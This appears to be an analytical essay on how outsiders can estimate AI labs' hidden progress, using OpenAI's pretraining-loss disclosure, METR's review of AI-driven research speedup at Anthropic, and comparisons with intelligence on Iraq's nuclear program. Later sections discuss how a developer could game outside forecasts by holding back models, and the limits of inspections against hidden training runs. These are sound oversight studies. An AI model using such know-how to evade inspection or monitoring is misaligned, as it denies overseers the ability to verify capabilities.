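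On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its models going back to 2022, providing the most useful test of how well outsiders can judge a known company. The measurements cover pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want.

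OpenAI measured pretraining with log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability p that it assigned to the actual next word, for instance "chocolate". Do this for all N pieces of a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

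A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 37%, 40%, and 47% for the correct next piece of text.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

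The exact ratio may be off for several reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could raise a model's loss even if the model had not got worse, which might make the early part of the curve look too flat. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledged having little test data that its models had not seen. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

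Nobody outside OpenAI could check the measurements. Albright could trust the monthly reports from Iraq's separators partly because their writers had not meant them for outsiders, whereas OpenAI chose what to publish. Its chief scientist also wanted other companies to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. However, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledges that publication gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A company would have little reason to accept that disadvantage to publish invented numbers. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve, which also falls over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

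*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined capability scale and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only the loss record would have thought the two models were about equally capable.

### What outsiders had worked out beforehand

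Before the disclosure, outsiders had argued for more than a year about whether pretraining had stalled. Raschka had maintained that it had not and read the new figures as confirmation, which they clearly are for 2026. But Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. So people who said OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were mostly right about that period, and anyone who assumed its base models were steadily improving in secret had overestimated them.

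Earlier guesses about OpenAI had been wilder. In the months before GPT-4's release, a popular graphic showed it with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the figure. OpenAI has never published the real one, but later unofficial estimates were below 2 trillion.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders could have anticipated most of the 2026 jump. Observers widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated ideas and used computing power it already had, so the steep rise would be a one-time catch-up rather than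 a lasting change of pace. The explanation is reasonable, and gw is right that METR should have considered it, but gw put it together after seeing the curve. The public clues pointed to an improvement in early 2026 but didn't indicate how large it would be.

Public test scores showed no clear sign of the February 2026 change either. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 that December, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Scores rose at a rate of about 12 points a year up to December and 15 a year over the next three months, but each score could be off by about two points, so the difference means little. March was also very soon after the change, and a benchmark might have revealed it later.

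Outsiders had detected an earlier acceleration that the loss record misses. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four public measures had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, a programming test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. Test scores picked up the gains from reinforcement learning, while the loss record picked up the gains in pretraining, so using both reveals more than using two sets of similar benchmarks.

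Others tried to reconstruct pretraining progress from public materials. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined published model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every combination. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were careful, but they used less than a millionth of the computing that outsiders think went into GPT-4, and they tested only published methods, so they cannot show what companies had discovered and kept secret.

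### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR investigate whether AI was speeding up its own research. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, the investigators studied internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when the investigators included other companies' models.

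This surprised many informed outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already accelerating research much more than he had realized or expected.

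One outside inference had come close. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July 2026, in one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents had probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But a company's models do not necessarily improve at the same rate, because its researchers also share a limited supply of chips.

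Mowshowitz thinks internal data were decisive. He writes that from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page to which its owner still adds comments.

He says Anthropic's pace, measured by ordinary public scores, roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may simply have reached the same improvement later.

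This matters more for explaining the acceleration than for measuring it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, which could compound as the models improve. If nostalgebraist is right, much of the gain came from a method that Anthropic adopted late, and the acceleration need not continue. METR's access to confidential evidence did not settle the question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, as the separators had for Albright and for Davis and Kay.

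Readers cannot weigh most of that evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The public does at least know that material was redacted and whether METR's findings depended on it, because METR had kept the right to disclose both.

The redactions could also change a reader's impression. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated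 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than Iraq's equipment did. To detect calutrons in the 1980s, a government would have had to watch foundries, generator makers and pump makers in many countries, while a government tracking advanced chips can start with a handful of designers and factories. A large secret AI project is therefore harder to equip than Iraq's was, at least until a country can make enough advanced chips by itself, which is why the Shenzhen prototype matters.

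A trained model is a set of files that can be copied, unlike the 15 kg or so of weapon-grade uranium Iraq needed for its first bomb. Someone who steals the files gets the result of a huge training run without needing the chips, power or building for it, and the original owner still has a copy. Counting chips would not reveal the theft. Researchers can also carry useful training methods in their heads.

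A forbidden AI training run leaves no residue on the chips comparable to the uranium particles that survived the refurbishment of Iran's Kalaye workshop. Inspectors would depend on logs, power records and monitoring devices, most of which help only if they were in place before the run and protected from tampering. A late inspection of an AI site could therefore reveal much less than a late inspection of an enrichment plant.

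Resolution 687 gave inspectors in Iraq a right of access, whereas METR went to Anthropic by invitation and could not publish what the company redacted. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that companies had agreed under the White House Accords to develop safety standards, but such an agreement does not give outsiders a right to enter a laboratory unannounced.

A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so the question of when Iraq would have enough was fairly clear. AI capability rises gradually and unevenly, so analysts have to specify which tasks a forecast covers. AI companies also release new models every few months, which lets outsiders check their forecasts regularly, while analysts of Iraq got one such check, after the Gulf War.

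### How to state confidence

The estimates of Iraq's program suggest that analysts should give separate levels of confidence for whether a project exists, what method it uses, how large it is and when it will succeed. In 1989 American agencies were right that Iraq had a program, wrong about its method and size, and close on the date partly by luck. A single rating of "moderate confidence" would have hidden these differences. An analyst could similarly be almost certain that a company has an unreleased model, fairly confident that it is better than the public one, and quite unsure why. The practical objection is that busy officials want one answer and, if given four, may remember only the most alarming.

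Analysts should also say what their search could have found. Suppose one gives a 10% chance that a state has a hidden project of 100,000 chips, split evenly between a single large site and many small ones. A satellite search would miss a single site 20% of the time and scattered sites 90% of the time. If there were no project, the search would correctly find nothing 95% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden project is:

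(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.055 / 0.910, or about 6%

The chance of a single large site falls from 5% to about 1%, but the chance of scattered sites hardly changes. An analyst who had considered only large sites would have lowered their estimate from 10% to about 2% and overlooked the scattered ones, much as people looking for centrifuges in Iraq overlooked the magnets.

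These numbers are guesses, but the analyst can test how much they matter. If the search missed scattered sites anywhere from 70% to 95% of the time, the answer would range only from 5% to just over 6%. The starting figure of 10% matters much more. Analysts who disagree about it will still disagree afterwards, but writing the numbers down makes clear where they differ.

Deciding in advance what evidence would lower an estimate helps analysts avoid the mistake some made in 2002, when they treated every Iraqi denial as further proof. Someone who suspects that a company has a large secret lead might say that two more releases close to the existing trend would reduce that suspicion. But a developer that knows the test could try to pass it, for example by holding back its best model. Official limits have the same weakness. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage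 companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Several different measures are harder to manipulate than one, though they take more work to collect.

Analysts need to know how insiders define a figure before drawing conclusions from it. Inspectors who misunderstood "availability" could have overestimated the output of Iraq's test separators by a factor of two and a half. Analysts could make similar mistakes with "eight times as much code" and "twice the pace on well-defined tasks." If a company won't fully explain a figure because the explanation would help competitors, analysts should widen the range of their estimates.

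An estimate should state its conditions in the same sentence as the date they affect. "A crude bomb within a year if Iraq diverts its reactor fuel" is harder to misquote than a date with the condition in a footnote. Officials in 1990 and 2002 knew the conditions and emphasized the frightening part anyway. This wording would not have stopped them, but it would have made the omission easier for others to spot.

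The most serious objection is that missing a dangerous AI project could be far worse than raising a false alarm, so analysts should lean towards the worst case. William Graham made much the same argument about Iraq in 1990 when he wanted to reverse the burden of proof. The harms do differ, but that affects what governments should do about a given probability and doesn't change the probability itself. A government may decide that a 6% chance of a hidden project justifies asking for inspections, so its analysts don't need to report a higher figure.
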